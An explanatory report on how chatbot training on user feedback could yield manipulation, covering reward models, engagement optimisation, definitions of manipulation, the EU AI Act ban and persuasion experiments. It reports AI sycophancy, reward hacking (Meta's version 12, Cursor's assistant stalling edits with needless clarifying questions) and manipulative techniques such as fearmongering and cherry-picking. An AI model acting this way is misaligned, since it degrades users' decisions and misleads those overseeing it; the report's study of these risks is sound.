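# Could AI systems manipulate people through language, and how much feedback data would they need?

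## How a chatbot is trained and how it can learn from its users

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Today's widely used chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, run on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue text. The companies that run these chatbots can record how millions of people react to the replies, and they use some of those reactions in further training. This raises the worry that a system rewarded in training for getting certain reactions from many people might learn which words influence them, even if nobody intended it to persuade. People have a similar worry about recommendation algorithms, the systems that choose which existing videos or posts to show each user.

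How seriously to take the risk of manipulation depends on which user reactions the company records, how training uses them, and how often that training happens.

### From text to conversation

A chatbot's training begins with predicting the next word in a sentence. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". The model's early predictions are close to random. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the large set of numbers that determine its output, to make likely continuations more probable, and repeats this across millions of sentences. Since "right", "around" and "back" would all fit, the finished model chooses among plausible words with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers.

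At this stage the model does little except complete text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, compares how two models respond to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta that has not been through those stages, names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order about faith-based charities and some facts about the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through them, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

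Those later stages, called post-training, come after the first pass over text and shape how the model answers people. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate chosen example conversations. The model is still trained to predict words, but each text is now a question followed by a good answer. Imitation is limited because it pushes the model towards particular wordings without showing it which of two acceptable answers is better or which answers to avoid.

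Reinforcement learning fills that gap by making high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring replies less likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this for ChatGPT. OpenAI gives the model a prompt, has it write responses, rates them, and updates the model towards the higher-rated ones. The rating combines several differently weighted reward signals, which cover whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. An outsider can therefore infer little just from knowing that a company trains on thumbs-up data, because much depends on how the signals are weighted. OpenAI found this in April 2025, when an update to its GPT-4o model shifted the balance between them and made ChatGPT noticeably more flattering.

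### What a reward model does

Although software can check whether a sum is right, it cannot directly check whether a person would have liked a reply. Reinforcement learning also generates more practice replies than any company could have people judge. Developers therefore train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the score a reply would get, based for example on a thumbs-up or a change of opinion. They usually make one by altering a language model to output a single number instead of words. Its training data often consist of pairs of replies to the same prompt, with a record of which one a person preferred.

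Suppose a user writes that they plan to leave their job and trade shares full time, and the chatbot has two candidate replies. Reply A is "That takes courage. Go for it." Reply B is "How long could you live on your savings?" A reward model trained on users' preferences might give A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. (The numbers are invented.) The standard formula, which Lambert sets out, turns the gap between the scores into a probability that a person would prefer A:

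$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. A gap of 1 gives about 0.73, so the model predicts that roughly 73 people in 100 would pick A. A gap of 0 gives 0.5, and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. Only the gap matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would also give about 0.73.

Training adjusts the reward model after each real choice a person makes. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that choice. If this user picks A, the error is about 0.31. If the user picks B, it is about 1.31, so the correction is larger. Over many such comparisons, the scores come to reflect whatever features are associated with a reply being chosen.

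This arithmetic includes no measure of truth or of the user's interests. As Lambert points out, the chosen reply is only the better of the two, and both may be wrong. The formula also works the same way whatever "preferred" stands for, so a developer can replace the user's choice with a record of which reply kept the user talking, or which one changed the user's mind, without changing anything else.

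### Choosing a reply without retraining

A reward model is useful even to someone who never touches the chatbot's weights. In best-of-n selection, the operator draws n candidate replies, has the reward model score them all, and sends the user the one with the highest score. This works because of the randomness in the chatbot's output, which makes the n candidates differ. The chatbot itself stays as it was. (A close relative, rejection sampling, goes one step further and fine-tunes the chatbot on the winning replies, which does change it.)

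Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with fictional characters, tried the method on its users early on. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the researchers trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would keep the conversation going. In one set of trials, the system generated four candidate replies each time and sent the one with the highest score. The researchers measured the effect with A/B tests, in which a company randomly gives each user one of two versions of a product and compares how the two groups behave. With the reward model, conversations were up to 70% longer than with the same chatbot alone, and user retention rose by more than 30%. The results show that selecting among replies can by itself change how much people use a product, but the figures are a poor guide to what the method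 would add to a current chatbot, because the underlying model was small even for its time.

With best-of-n selection, the operator pays for n replies and uses only one. Every reward model also makes mistakes, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, explains that a larger n makes it more likely that one of the replies will score well only because the reward model is wrong about it.

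Reinforcement learning has the same problem, and Meta has published an unusually open account of it. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, which Meta developed with the stated goal of raising engagement. After the public launch, they tested each new version for seven days, typically giving it to 10% of traffic while another 10% kept the old one. They measured breadth, the average share of periods in the test week in which a user engaged at all, and depth, the average amount of engagement among the users who did. Seven of the eight versions deployed after launch did better than the baseline, with the largest gains reaching 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. These are relative changes, so an 8.8% gain would raise a breadth of 50% to about 54%.

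Version 12 was the exception. On prompts from user traffic, the reward model scored its replies above those of the previous version 70.7% of the time, well above the 50 to 65% typical of successful versions. With real users, breadth rose only 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%. The training had produced replies that the reward model overrated. Meta's team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning sign. A reward model can guide training only where its predictions are accurate, and the company needed tests with real users to find those limits.

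### Learning and adapting

In the sense of learning used so far, a chatbot normally does not learn to handle a user better with each message. Its weights stay fixed during a chat and change only when the company retrains the model. According to a University of Sydney (2025) article for general readers, ChatGPT does not learn from a user's prompts on an ongoing basis.

A chatbot can adapt to a user during a conversation because everything said so far is part of the text that the model continues. A user who mentions a sick parent in the first message may get gentler replies in the tenth. The model can take only a limited amount of text into account at once, called the context length. Details from the start of a very long conversation can therefore drop out, as the software developer Simon Willison notes, and a new chat starts without the earlier conversation. Products can carry information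 between chats by storing notes. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail among the sources that ChatGPT may draw on. The application supplies this material to a model whose weights are the same for everyone using it.

Retraining can let one person's reaction affect what other people read. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations unless they opt out. The company excludes temporary chats and, by default, business customers' data. According to *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, OpenAI may also use ChatGPT's stored notes, called memories, to improve its models unless the user turns this off.

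Adaptation and retraining would produce different kinds of influence. Adaptation can fit an argument to one person, using what that person has disclosed. Retraining can discover what works on people in general, but it requires reactions from many people. After collecting those reactions, the company can test the new model before releasing it.

That gap can be as short as about five hours at Cursor, a company that makes a coding assistant. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company collects billions of tokens (fragments of words) from users' interactions with the current version, turns the users' responses into reward, adjusts all the weights, runs a set of tests and releases the result. In one A/B test, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. But the assistant also began putting off risky edits by asking clarifying questions,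 because the reward function had no penalty for code it had not written. The team noticed the falling rate of edits and changed the reward. This is still retraining by a company, and the episode involved computer code and no attempt at persuasion, but it shows that training on live reactions can produce an unplanned way of dealing with users.

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Liu (2026) gave an open model of 27 billion parameters access to its own weights and its graded answers. The model edited the weights itself, without a training run, and its accuracy on problems it had never seen rose by 6.6 points. In present products, a chatbot in an ordinary conversation has neither that access nor graded answers, so it still can't change its own weights as it talks to users.

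### Three things to train for

The word "feedback" covers at least three targets, and much confusion about AI persuasion comes from treating them as one.

Approval means that the user liked the reply. Engagement means that the user stayed or came back. The third target, change of belief or action, means that the user thinks or does something different after the conversation. In the case of the would-be share trader, these targets can favor different replies. The encouraging Reply A might win on approval. Reply B invites an answer by asking a question, so a reward model trained on whether users write back could well rank it first. Ranking the replies by change of belief requires somebody to decide which way the user ought to move, and a brokerage and a worried spouse would rank them in opposite orders.

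Companies draw some of these distinctions themselves. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users got done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. It also says it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which is a measure of engagement, though a company can track a measure without training on it. Meta's engagement project also mixed its targets. The main reward came from trained annotators who judged which of two replies was more engaging, and predictions of user behaviour were secondary. A/B tests then measured what users actually did.

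Researchers have built systems for the third target as well. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) asked people in the UK for their opinion on a political issue before and after a conversation, and trained a reward model to predict the change. At each turn, their system generated at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one predicted to move the person furthest towards a position fixed in advance. This best-of-n selection doesn't change the chatbot's weights, so they could use it even on commercial models whose weights they could not modify.

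Advertising is the nearest commercial case of training a model to get people to act. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that rewrites advertisers' copy. The researchers took past ads that differed only in their wording and treated the version with more clicks per view as preferred. They trained a reward model on these pairs, then used it to train the language model with reinforcement learning. In a ten-week A/B test with nearly 35,000 advertisers, those given this model had a click-through rate 6.7% higher than those given a model trained only to imitate curated ads. Ads are one-way text, not conversation, and a click is a small act. The researchers treat clicks as a stand-in for purchases, which are too rare to give a clean signal.

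There is therefore no single answer to how much data a system would need to become more persuasive. Every conversation automatically produces a record of engagement, and Irvine and colleagues had 50 million partial conversations to draw on. Approval data depends on users choosing to give it, or on paid annotators. Measuring a change of belief requires asking the person twice, and Hackenburg and colleagues trained their reward model on 56,283 conversations. These totals reflect what each team could collect, which may be far more or far less than the task required. Labels also differ in how much information each one provides. Nie and colleagues found users' behaviour so noisy, even after heavy filtering, that they gave it only a secondary role, while Jiang and colleagues needed thousands of viewers to rate a single piece of ad text. A small set of direct measurements of opinion could in principle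 teach a system more about persuasion than a far larger record of engagement.

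## What separates manipulation from persuasion

Rewarding a chatbot for changing people's minds does not by itself make it manipulative. Talking someone out of a ruinous loan may change their opinion as much as talking someone into one, so distinguishing the two cases requires looking at how the chatbot changed the person's mind.

### One loan, five kinds of influence

Suppose a borrower asks a lender's chatbot whether to repay €10,000 over three years or seven, at 8% interest either way. Over three years, the borrower would pay about €313 a month and €1,280 in total interest. Over seven years, the monthly payment would fall to about €156, but the total interest would rise to about €3,090, so the lender would earn more.

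In rational persuasion, the chatbot gives reasons that the borrower can inspect. It might recommend a seven-year loan because the borrower's income is irregular, and set out both totals. Such advice can still lead to harm. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, give the example of someone who is persuaded by good reasons to serve a child a nutritious meal, without knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

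Manipulation bypasses the borrower's judgement. If the borrower has mentioned worrying about being a bad parent, the chatbot might reply that high monthly payments lead families to let their children down. This reply exploits the borrower's fear without helping them compare the loans.

Deception means causing a false belief, for example by telling the borrower that the seven-year loan is cheaper overall. An honest arithmetic mistake would not count. Deception is usually considered a type of manipulation, since manipulation can also work without falsehood, such as by playing on someone's fear. Many definitions require the deceiver to disbelieve the claim, which is hard to apply to a chatbot, so El-Sayed and colleagues require only that a system systematically induces false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth.

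Coercion removes the acceptable alternatives. If the chatbot tells the borrower that the lender will call in their overdraft tomorrow unless they sign for seven years, the borrower understands exactly what is happening. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) points out that coercion even depends on the victim thinking clearly enough to see that only one option is left.

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or good for them. If the borrower writes that seven years sounds sensible, a sycophantic chatbot calls it a smart choice, and it would have said the same about three years. Unlike the other kinds of influence, sycophancy doesn't steer users toward an outcome chosen in advance. It can still make those other kinds more effective by building trust, because people are more easily influenced by something they trust.

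Real conversations mix persuasion and manipulation. A fitness coach may cite sound medical evidence and shame a client about their body in the same session. It therefore often makes more sense to ask whether a particular remark was manipulative than whether the whole conversation was.

### What makes influence manipulative

Philosophers agree on many examples of manipulation but not on a definition. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018; revised by Robert Noggle, March 2026) sorts most proposed definitions into three groups.

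One group of theories defines manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. The standard example is a subliminal advert that makes people buy a drink without thinking about it. Real subliminal adverts almost certainly don't work that well, and the definition excludes everyday manipulation such as guilt trips, which people have usually thought about a good deal before they give in. A definition that covered every non-rational influence would include too much, such as graphic warnings about smoking.

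On the trickery account, a manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, an exaggerated fear or attention to the wrong thing. Iago does this to Othello, and the remark about letting children down has the same effect on the borrower. But nagging is a standard example of manipulation, and a teenager who nags a parent every day for a new phone isn't tricking anyone.

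The pressure account treats manipulation as a kind of pressure that falls between rational persuasion and coercion. Nagging fits this account. So does a doctor who pressures a patient by showing that refusing a drug will cause displeasure, though the patient could still refuse. Pure misdirection is a counterexample because it involves no pressure. Most defenders of the account claim only that some manipulation is pressure.

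Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure covers more cases than using one alone, but it doesn't explain what the two have in common. Noggle argues that both induce mistakes. A trick produces a faulty state of mind, and pressure gets people to act against their better judgement. Shlomo Cohen thinks no strict definition is possible and identifies manipulation by its resemblance to clear cases.

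Susser and colleagues offer a different test, which has been influential in writing about technology. They define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence the target isn't aware of. They imagine friends who parade fine martinis in front of someone who shouldn't drink. This is temptation but not manipulation, because it happens in the open. Other friends secretly agree to post articles about the calories in alcohol where the drinker will see them, which is manipulation even though the drinker would agree that the result is better.

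Peer pressure is the obvious counterexample to the hidden-influence account, since the target will almost certainly notice it. The martini case shows another weakness, because the account counts relevant information as manipulative when there is a concealed plan behind it. Still, the account fits chatbots better than it fits peer pressure among teenagers, because a borrower can read every word of a chatbot's reply and have no idea what the lender rewarded in training.

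### Definitions made for AI

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, break the problem into incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

Training creates an incentive to influence people when doing so would raise the system's reward. If the lender rewards the system for signed seven-year loans, training favours whatever wording produces signatures. Rewards for approval or engagement also create incentives to influence people, but not towards a particular decision about the loan. An incentive doesn't guarantee manipulation, because training may never find the behaviour that would earn the reward. Manipulation can also appear without an incentive, for instance when a language model imitates manipulative dialogue from novels.

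Covertness, the degree to which people don't know how a system is trying to change them, is hard to measure. Asking users whether a chatbot influenced them may prompt them to say yes, and even the chatbot's developers may not understand its strategy. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) therefore treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation that sometimes fails.

Judging whether influence is harmful requires a comparison with what would have happened without it. For the loan this is fairly simple, at least if the borrower would have chosen three years and could have afforded it. It is much harder for political opinions, where somebody has to decide which changes count as harm. Treating all influence as harmful would not work, because a program that picks mathematics exercises for students is useless unless it changes what they believe about mathematics.

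El-Sayed and colleagues call a chatbot's output manipulative if it is likely to shape people's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by exploiting cognitive biases or misrepresenting information, and is likely to degrade their decision-making. The mechanisms they list include false claims of expertise, fearmongering, loaded default options and cherry-picking. They also list tailoring an argument to the individual, but see little harm in that alone because good advice is often personal.

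This approach separates process harm, the damage to someone's ability to decide for themselves, from outcome harm, the damage done by the decision. A borrower frightened into a loan that happens to suit them has suffered only process harm. A tester can look for manipulative techniques in a transcript before anybody has lost money, but can't tell from the transcript how much effect those techniques had. Using these definitions at Google DeepMind, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* that how often a model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how much people changed.

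### Manipulation without intentions

Intent is the hardest of Carroll and colleagues' four elements to apply to a machine. Noggle imagines an algorithm that tests different versions of a platform's interface and keeps whatever increases a targeted behaviour, such as buying a product. It could easily settle on features that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. One response is to deny that manipulation needs intent, and another is to deny that the algorithm manipulates. Between these positions, some philosophers say that the algorithm manipulates in a looser sense, or that manipulation is a kind of carelessness about whether an influence gives people good reasons. On that last view, an algorithm that selects only for results would plausibly count as manipulative.

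Manipulation probably doesn't require conscious intent, even in humans. Kate Manne describes a woman who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. She seems to be trying to make them feel guilty, though not consciously.

Carroll and colleagues propose a less demanding notion of intent: a system has intent if its behaviour can be understood as part of reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. One test is whether the chatbot would switch to flattering borrowers if frightening them stopped producing signatures, which would suggest that its influence was systematic and not accidental. This notion is more useful for a report on what training can produce, because requiring a conscious wish to manipulate would either rule out intent in every present chatbot by definition or turn the question into one about machine consciousness, and neither would help the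 borrower. Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible even when a system has intent in this sense.

### The "hacking humans" argument

A much stronger claim is associated with the historian Yuval Noah Harari: with enough data, a machine could "hack" human beings much as an intruder hacks a computer. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. People's decisions follow regularities that others can exploit.
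2. Data about people reveal those regularities.
3. Language can trigger them.
4. A decision triggered in this way gets round the person's choice.

People do have predictable biases that others can exploit. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% survive it than if they hear that 10% die. Susser and colleagues describe how Uber's app told drivers who tried to stop work that they were $10 short of an arbitrary earnings figure. The objection is that these biases may be weak, since one that shows up clearly across thousands of people may make no difference to most of them. Hypnosis and subliminal messages would come closest to hacking a person's mind, but much of their reputation is exaggerated.

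Data could also plausibly reveal people's weaknesses. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook document about detecting when teenagers felt stressed, anxious or useless. Facebook called the report misleading and said it did not offer such detection for targeting adverts. Whether knowing about a weakness makes it possible to use it is an open question. In their UK experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found only small gains from fitting arguments to the individual, but other researchers have found larger gains from matching messages to personality.

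Chatbots can change people's minds through language, but Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that the experiments don't show words bypassing people's judgment. Replies containing many facts were the most persuasive, and people can inspect a factual claim and reject it, though few will check every one and some may be false. He also thinks persuading people is easy compared with getting their attention, which experimenters do by paying them.

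The last step is the weakest. The philosopher Sarah Buss argues that manipulation typically leaves the target to make a choice, and even relies on that choice. A borrower who wrongly believes that the longer loan is cheaper still weighs the options and picks one. The choice is worse by the borrower's own standards, which is a real loss, but nobody else has taken control of the decision.

The argument leaves open the possibility that a machine could change the choices of a small share of people, though it doesn't establish that a machine could control a given person. If a certain phrase led 2 more borrowers in every 100 to take the longer loan, a lender with a million borrowers would sell 20,000 more long loans, even though the phrase made no difference to most borrowers' choices.

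### How far honest persuasion could go

An AI might not need to exploit people's weaknesses to become very influential. Binder (2026) argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* that the easiest way to persuade people is to find something that is in their interests and show them the evidence. He compares a good persuader to a market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell shares and earns the difference between the two prices. Buyers and sellers also gain, because they can trade when they want to.

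His main example is Lyndon Johnson, who became the Democratic leader in the US Senate when the post carried almost no formal power. Johnson treated all 203 committee seats as possible trades. He persuaded senators to swap seats, and many knew they owed him for a committee they valued more. He did the same with votes, campaign money and local projects, and became very powerful although many senators disliked and distrusted him.

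An AI could track the wishes of far more people and search through far more possible deals than a human could. Binder therefore sees rational persuasion as a lower bound on how persuasive AI could become, and expects that bound to be well above human ability for sufficiently intelligent systems. He sees a collective danger, because each person gains from their own deal but might prefer that the AI not become so powerful. A person who refused would lose the whole benefit and barely slow the AI down. Competing AIs might offer better terms and take smaller cuts, but he doubts that the competition would stay even.

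This argument relies on an imperfect analogy and has no measurements to support it. Johnson also cajoled and harassed people, and his position let him arrange what they wanted. A chatbot that can only talk has less to trade, although Binder replies that an AI's expertise would often let it solve people's problems directly. If he is even partly right, checking conversations for manipulation would miss the problem, because each conversation would pass.

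### Hard cases

Suppose the lender's chatbot tells the borrower only that the seven-year loan halves the monthly payment. This is true and relevant, but it leaves out about €1,810 in extra interest. Carroll and colleagues give a similar example, in which someone who wants to keep you off a plane tells you about real, recent crashes. El-Sayed and colleagues include this kind of cherry-picking on their list, and it counts as manipulation under the trickery account if the borrower ends up with a distorted picture.

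Yet a barrister also presents one side, and nobody calls that manipulation, because everyone in court knows the barrister's role. The borrower's case likewise depends on whether they know the chatbot's role. A borrower who takes it for an adviser will assume that it would have mentioned a large extra cost. This distinction matters when interpreting persuasion experiments, because researchers often instruct the model to argue for one side. Akbulut and colleagues gave slanted information even to the comparison group, who read cards and did not use the chatbot. A change of opinion under such conditions is evidence of persuasion, but showing that manipulation caused it requires further evidence.

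Flattery is harder to judge when the user enjoys it. A borrower who reads "You clearly understand money better than most people" is under no pressure and may suffer no harm. Buss would add that much human manipulation is benign, including courtship. But the borrower's enjoyment can't settle whether the flattery is manipulative, because flattery works by being enjoyable. There is little wrong with flattery that only makes the conversation more pleasant, but it damages the borrower's decision if it makes them too confident to compare interest rates. A thumbs-up looks the same in both cases, which is one reason training on approval can reward flattery.

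Undisclosed promotion is a clearer case. A comparison chatbot might present itself as neutral but recommend one lender because that lender pays for it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user, and the chatbot's recommendation fits that definition even if the loan is decent and every statement about it is true. It also counts as trickery, because the borrower falsely believes the chatbot is neutral. Clearly labelling the recommendation as paid would remove most of the objection, even if the wording stayed the same.

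### The European Union's ban

The EU's AI Act prohibits some manipulative systems outright, in Article 5(1)(a). According to the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices*, the ban applies only if four conditions hold together:

- Somebody places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
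- Those techniques have the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link from the technique through the distorted behaviour to the harm.

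The law is broader than the hidden-influence account in two respects. Although it uses the word "purposefully", it does not require that a human intended the manipulation. The Commission's guidelines cover, for example, a system that picked up manipulative techniques from its training data. The ban also extends to techniques that people notice but cannot resist.

The harm condition makes the ban much narrower, because process harm alone is not enough. Recital 29, part of the Act's preamble, refers to sufficiently important adverse effects on physical or psychological health or on financial interests. It is unclear whether €1,810 in extra interest would qualify, and the Commission wants the prohibitions read narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Undisclosed promotion of a decent loan would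 probably fall outside the ban, though other consumer law could still apply.

It would also be difficult to prove that a particular borrower would otherwise have decided differently, but easier to show an effect across a large group. If the lender had A/B tested two versions of its chatbot, the difference in how many borrowers chose seven years would be direct evidence of the effect, and the lender would already have the data.

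The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce it since 2 August 2025. An amending regulation left the ban in place. That regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. These added bans start on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* from AKOS, the Slovenian regulator.

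How the manipulation ban will work in practice is still uncertain. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, as it acknowledged in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the article means. In early 2026, a year after the prohibitions took effect, no authority had announced any action under them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

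## How far a conversation with an AI can change minds

Researchers measure how much a chatbot changes people's opinions by asking for their views before and after a conversation with it. They have to ask because a change of opinion leaves no record to count, whereas a lender can compare two versions of its chatbot by counting signed loans.

### Measuring a change of opinion

In the usual design, participants first rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns each of them to a chatbot instructed to argue for the statement or to a control group. The control group has no persuasive conversation, though in some experiments its members chat with an AI about a neutral topic. Everyone then rates the statement again.

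Suppose five people talk to a chatbot that argues for lowering the voting age to 16. (The numbers are invented.)

| Person | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 70 |
| B | 35 | 40 |
| C | 50 | 50 |
| D | 45 | 43 |
| E | 50 | 62 |
| Average | 40 | 53 |

The control group also starts at an average of 40 and ends at 42, perhaps because the first questionnaire got people thinking. The chatbot's effect is the gap between the two groups afterwards, 53 − 42 = 11 percentage points (pp). Looking only at the people who talked to the chatbot would give 13 pp, which overstates the effect because the control group rose by 2 pp without the chatbot.

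Real groups rarely start exactly level, so researchers usually estimate the effect with an equation that allows for starting opinions:

$$\text{after}_i = a + b \cdot \text{before}_i + \tau \cdot T_i + e_i$$

Here $T_i$ is 1 if person $i$ talked to the persuasive chatbot and 0 if not, $\tau$ is the effect of talking to it, $b$ measures how strongly the first rating predicts the second, and $e_i$ is the part of the person's second rating that the equation doesn't explain.

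An effect of 11 points is an average across people, so it doesn't mean that 11% of them changed sides. In the example, person A accounted for most of the change, and person D ended up slightly further from the chatbot's position.

With only five people in each group, chance could easily produce a gap this large. For two groups of $n$ people each, the margin of error is roughly $1.96 \times s \times \sqrt{2/n}$, where $s$ is the typical spread of the second ratings after the equation adjusts for the first. If $s$ is 20 points, the margin is about 3.2 points either way with groups of 300 and about 0.8 with groups of 5,000, so larger experiments can detect differences that smaller ones might miss.

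Asking people how much they approved of the chatbot's arguments would not be a good substitute for measuring whether their attitudes changed. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* points out that people who like a message are often also persuaded by it, but that making them like it more does not necessarily change their attitudes.

### The size of the effect

Hackenburg and colleagues ran their *Levers* experiments in the UK between December 2024 and May 2025. They collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people and tested 19 models on 707 political issues. The conversations lasted two to ten turns, averaging seven turns and nine minutes. Across all conditions, the average persuasive effect was 9.4 percentage points.

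Conversation persuaded people more than a written message did. A 200-word argument by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 moved readers by 6.9 percentage points, and a conversation with the same model moved people by 3.6 points more, a 52% larger effect. For GPT-4o, the advantage was 2.9 points, or 41%. Seven turns of conversation probably also gave people more text to read than a 200-word message, so the back-and-forth may not explain the whole advantage.

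A month after people talked to GPT-4o, the researchers found that between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained.

Larger models were only modestly more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used for a model's first stage of training went with a gain of about 1.6 percentage points. Among the commercial models, differences in post-training evidently can matter more than a large increase in size. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o had an effect of 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are thought to be considerably larger. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size as the March version, had an effect of 8.6 points.

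To estimate how persuasive an AI could be under the best conditions, the researchers used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations whose combination of model, instructions, training and personal information was predicted to be most persuasive. The effect in those conversations was 15.9 pp. Among people who initially disagreed, it was 26.5 pp in the preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues and 26.1 pp in the version that *Science* accepted. These figures come from the best combinations the team tried, using models now well over a year old, and newer models may exceed them.

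Many people have probably given little thought to some of those 707 issues, so a choice between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris is a harder test. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk with an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election. They repeated the experiment for the 2025 Canadian federal election and the 2025 Polish presidential election. The conversations changed candidate preferences by more than video advertisements typically do. Pro-Trump chatbots moved Harris voters towards Trump and pro-Harris chatbots did the reverse, as Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports. The conversations lasted only three to five rounds, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

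The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to a press release from Nature Asia (2025), but the attempt still worked. Telling people that a chatbot is designed to persuade them may remove concealment, which is one element of manipulation, without removing the chatbot's influence.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared four chatbots with a video campaign ad in the same experiment. Both the chatbots and the video argued that immigrants living in the US illegally should qualify for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. The video, which ran for 30 to 60 seconds, raised the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points. The chatbots raised it by 20.3 points on average, but they had far more time to make their case. These figures measure changes in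 the share of supporters, so they aren't comparable with average movement on a 0 to 100 scale.

### Against skilled human persuaders

A good arguer who answers back is harder for an AI to beat than an advertisement, which most people can ignore. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of human persuaders, using 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people. Nobody told these people whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The AI models included versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini, and on political issues the researchers instructed them all to persuade by providing information.

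To find talented amateur persuaders, the researchers held a four-round tournament with 1,154 ordinary people and kept roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The persuaders had a strong reason to try, since the best performers could win £1,000. Later, 43 of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. They practised against the AI, reread their earlier conversations, and saw how much each one had changed the other person's view and what the AI would have written in their place.

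The table shows each group's effect compared with a neutral chat, and the AI's lead over that group. Each lead has a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points either way.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Laypeople who did well in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
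| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Skill helped, since the debaters had nearly twice the effect of random laypeople. Coaching may have helped a little more, but too little to distinguish from chance. In the two studies with laypeople and debaters, no individual had a higher estimated effect than the AI average. Among people who had opposed the statement they discussed, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human.

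The setting favoured the AI in some ways. Humans could not paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply. These rules kept AI-written text out of their messages but also slowed them down. Everyone typed to strangers, so the results are weak evidence about persuasion face to face or by friends, doctors or anyone else the listener already trusts.

The last experiment measured behaviour by letting people give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after the conversation. The researchers recruited 18 canvassers from a company that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI, Claude Opus 4.6, increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The bonus was small and people had only just received it, so persuading them to give larger amounts from their own savings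 might be much harder.

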